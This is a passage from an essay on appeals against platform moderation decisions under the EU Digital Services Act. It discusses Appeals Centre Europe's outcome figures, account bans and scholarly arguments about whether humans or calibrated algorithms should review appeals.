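The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user without judging the case. Users won 88% of the time, counting these default decisions. Defaults probably also explain much of the 85.5% success rate that Maynard reports for outside bodies in general, so platforms did not necessarily decide that share of cases wrongly.

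Even the 59% figure comes from an unusual set of disputes. About half of the cases the Centre examined concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. Three campaign groups submitted more than 1,000 of these disputes, and the Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Without those cases, the overall figure would be roughly 54%. That is still high, but it covers only people who were willing to fill in a form and wait an average of 65 days.

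Some reviews helped. A Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules required. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so about three months after the complaint. The Centre disagreed with the platform on 48% of the 229 nudity removals it could examine.

Account bans are a much bigger problem. They made up 44% of the disputes within the Centre's remit, but the Centre saw the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 cases. It overturned 35% of the bans it could examine, a lower share than for removed posts. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the post that had led to the ban, and in other cases sent only the user's profile description, which was of little use. A platform that can't find the post for an outside reviewer may also have trouble showing it to its own reviewers,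 though the Centre's figures don't show whether this happens.

The law gives users an independent person's opinion, but platforms can ignore it, and users who win often see no change. The Centre knows of only a handful of cases in which platforms acted on its more than 1,000 decisions for the three campaign groups. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports a similar problem at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where two of them work. The final outcome matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms.

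### The case for a human decision

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, bases the argument on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should judge each case on its own merits. A classifier judges the midwife's video by its resemblance to earlier videos. A person can notice what makes her case different, such as her demonstrating how to treat an infection, and decide that it matters even if nobody anticipated it. LLMs weaken this argument because they can process her explanation too. But somebody still has to be able to decide that the usual rule gives the wrong result, and models have so far made exceptions less readily than people.

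The American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several other reasons for putting a person in an automated process. The person might correct mistakes, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, take responsibility, help users deal with the system, or keep a job. Each purpose requires a different kind of reviewer. For example, a reviewer who corrects mistakes needs skill and time, while one who takes responsibility needs authority over the result.

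Griffin and Stallman think only some of these purposes justify human review of appeals. They reject preserving jobs as a reason, because moderation work is often miserable, and say that the DSA already makes platforms responsible for their decisions. They also doubt that a quick glance from a badly paid worker on the other side of the world does much for anyone's dignity.

That objection holds for quick glances, but not for a reviewer who reads the midwife's explanation and replies to it. Griffin and Stallman accept this for the most serious cases. They propose that anyone who loses all access to a platform should be able to appeal to a person and communicate with them properly, with narrow exceptions for cases such as spam. The EFF, an American digital rights group, wants human moderators to decide all appeals.

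### The case for better machines and better systems

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considered government decisions and found no general justification for such a right. Like machines, people judge cases by comparing them with earlier ones, and the reasons they give may not be their real ones. Huq tentatively preferred a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision". His idea of calibration covered fairness and due process as well as the statistical sense, in which a classifier's scores match how often the videos really break the rule.

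The experiments on people and software support part of this, since a right to a reviewer's decision may leave users worse off where the model is more accurate than the reviewer. Green's objection to oversight rules also gives some support to this conclusion.

But calibration is not enough. If one video in ten breaks the nudity rule, a classifier that gives every video a score of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which videos to remove. Calibration also depends on labels, so it can't show whether the people who supplied them were right about breastfeeding. And the midwife can't check a model's calibration from her own case. She would need an auditor with access to thousands of decisions, whereas she can request human review herself.

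Evelyn Douek makes a different objection in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), arguing that lawyers wrongly picture moderation as a long series of small trials. A platform's most important choices come earlier, when it designs its software, sets its thresholds and decides how many people to employ. Correcting decisions about single posts doesn't change these choices and helps only those who complain. Douek wants regulators to examine how the whole system works. In a passage that Griffin and Stallman quote, Douek adds that reviewing even just the appealed decisions would overload "anything but an impractically large workforce".

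The European figures make the argument about workload less convincing. Spending five minutes on each of the 165 million complaints would take about 13.75 million hours, or the work of roughly 3,800 full-time reviewers over the two years across all the platforms. That is about a quarter of the number of reviewers Facebook alone has had worldwide. Reviewers would also need to cover every EU language, and more people might complain if they knew a person would answer. Human review would therefore be expensive, but not impossible for companies of this size.

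Douek is right that individual appeals can't fix a badly designed system, but users need them as well as systemic fixes, which don't restore accounts already banned by mistake. Appeals can also help find faults in the system. The Slovak group digiQ, one of the three campaign groups, sent Appeals Centre Europe a series of disputes over hate speech, nearly all of it in Slovak. The Centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the disputes it examined. A regulator could then test a random sample of Slovak posts to see whether the problem is general or limited to the cases digiQ chose.

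### Which decisions users accept

One argument for human review is that people will accept decisions more readily if a person made them. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed American Facebook users a series of moderation decisions and varied whether each supposedly came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. People considered the expert panels more legitimate than the algorithms or the juries, but their views of legitimacy depended more on whether they agreed with the decision than on who had made it.

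So having a person decide may be less persuasive than having an expert decide, and neither will satisfy most people who think the result is wrong. But the study measured reactions to descriptions of a process, and someone who has just lost a business account might care much more about reaching a person.

In *Common Sense or Censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2023) also found no simple preference for human moderators. They asked 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal about the removal of hateful or profane comments. Participants considered removal by an algorithm more transparent than removal by a human, especially when nobody explained the decision. Referring participants to the platform's general guidelines for an explanation reduced their trust and made the outcome seem less fair. This suggests that the DSA's requirement to give specific reasons could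 matter to users as much as its requirement to involve a person.

Offering an appeal may not make people feel fairly treated either. In an online experiment, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) gave people different ways to contest a platform's decision to suspend an account. None of these options made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to object to automation, inconsistent enforcement or the purpose of moderation. A reviewer who can only decide whether a post broke the rules cannot answer these objections.
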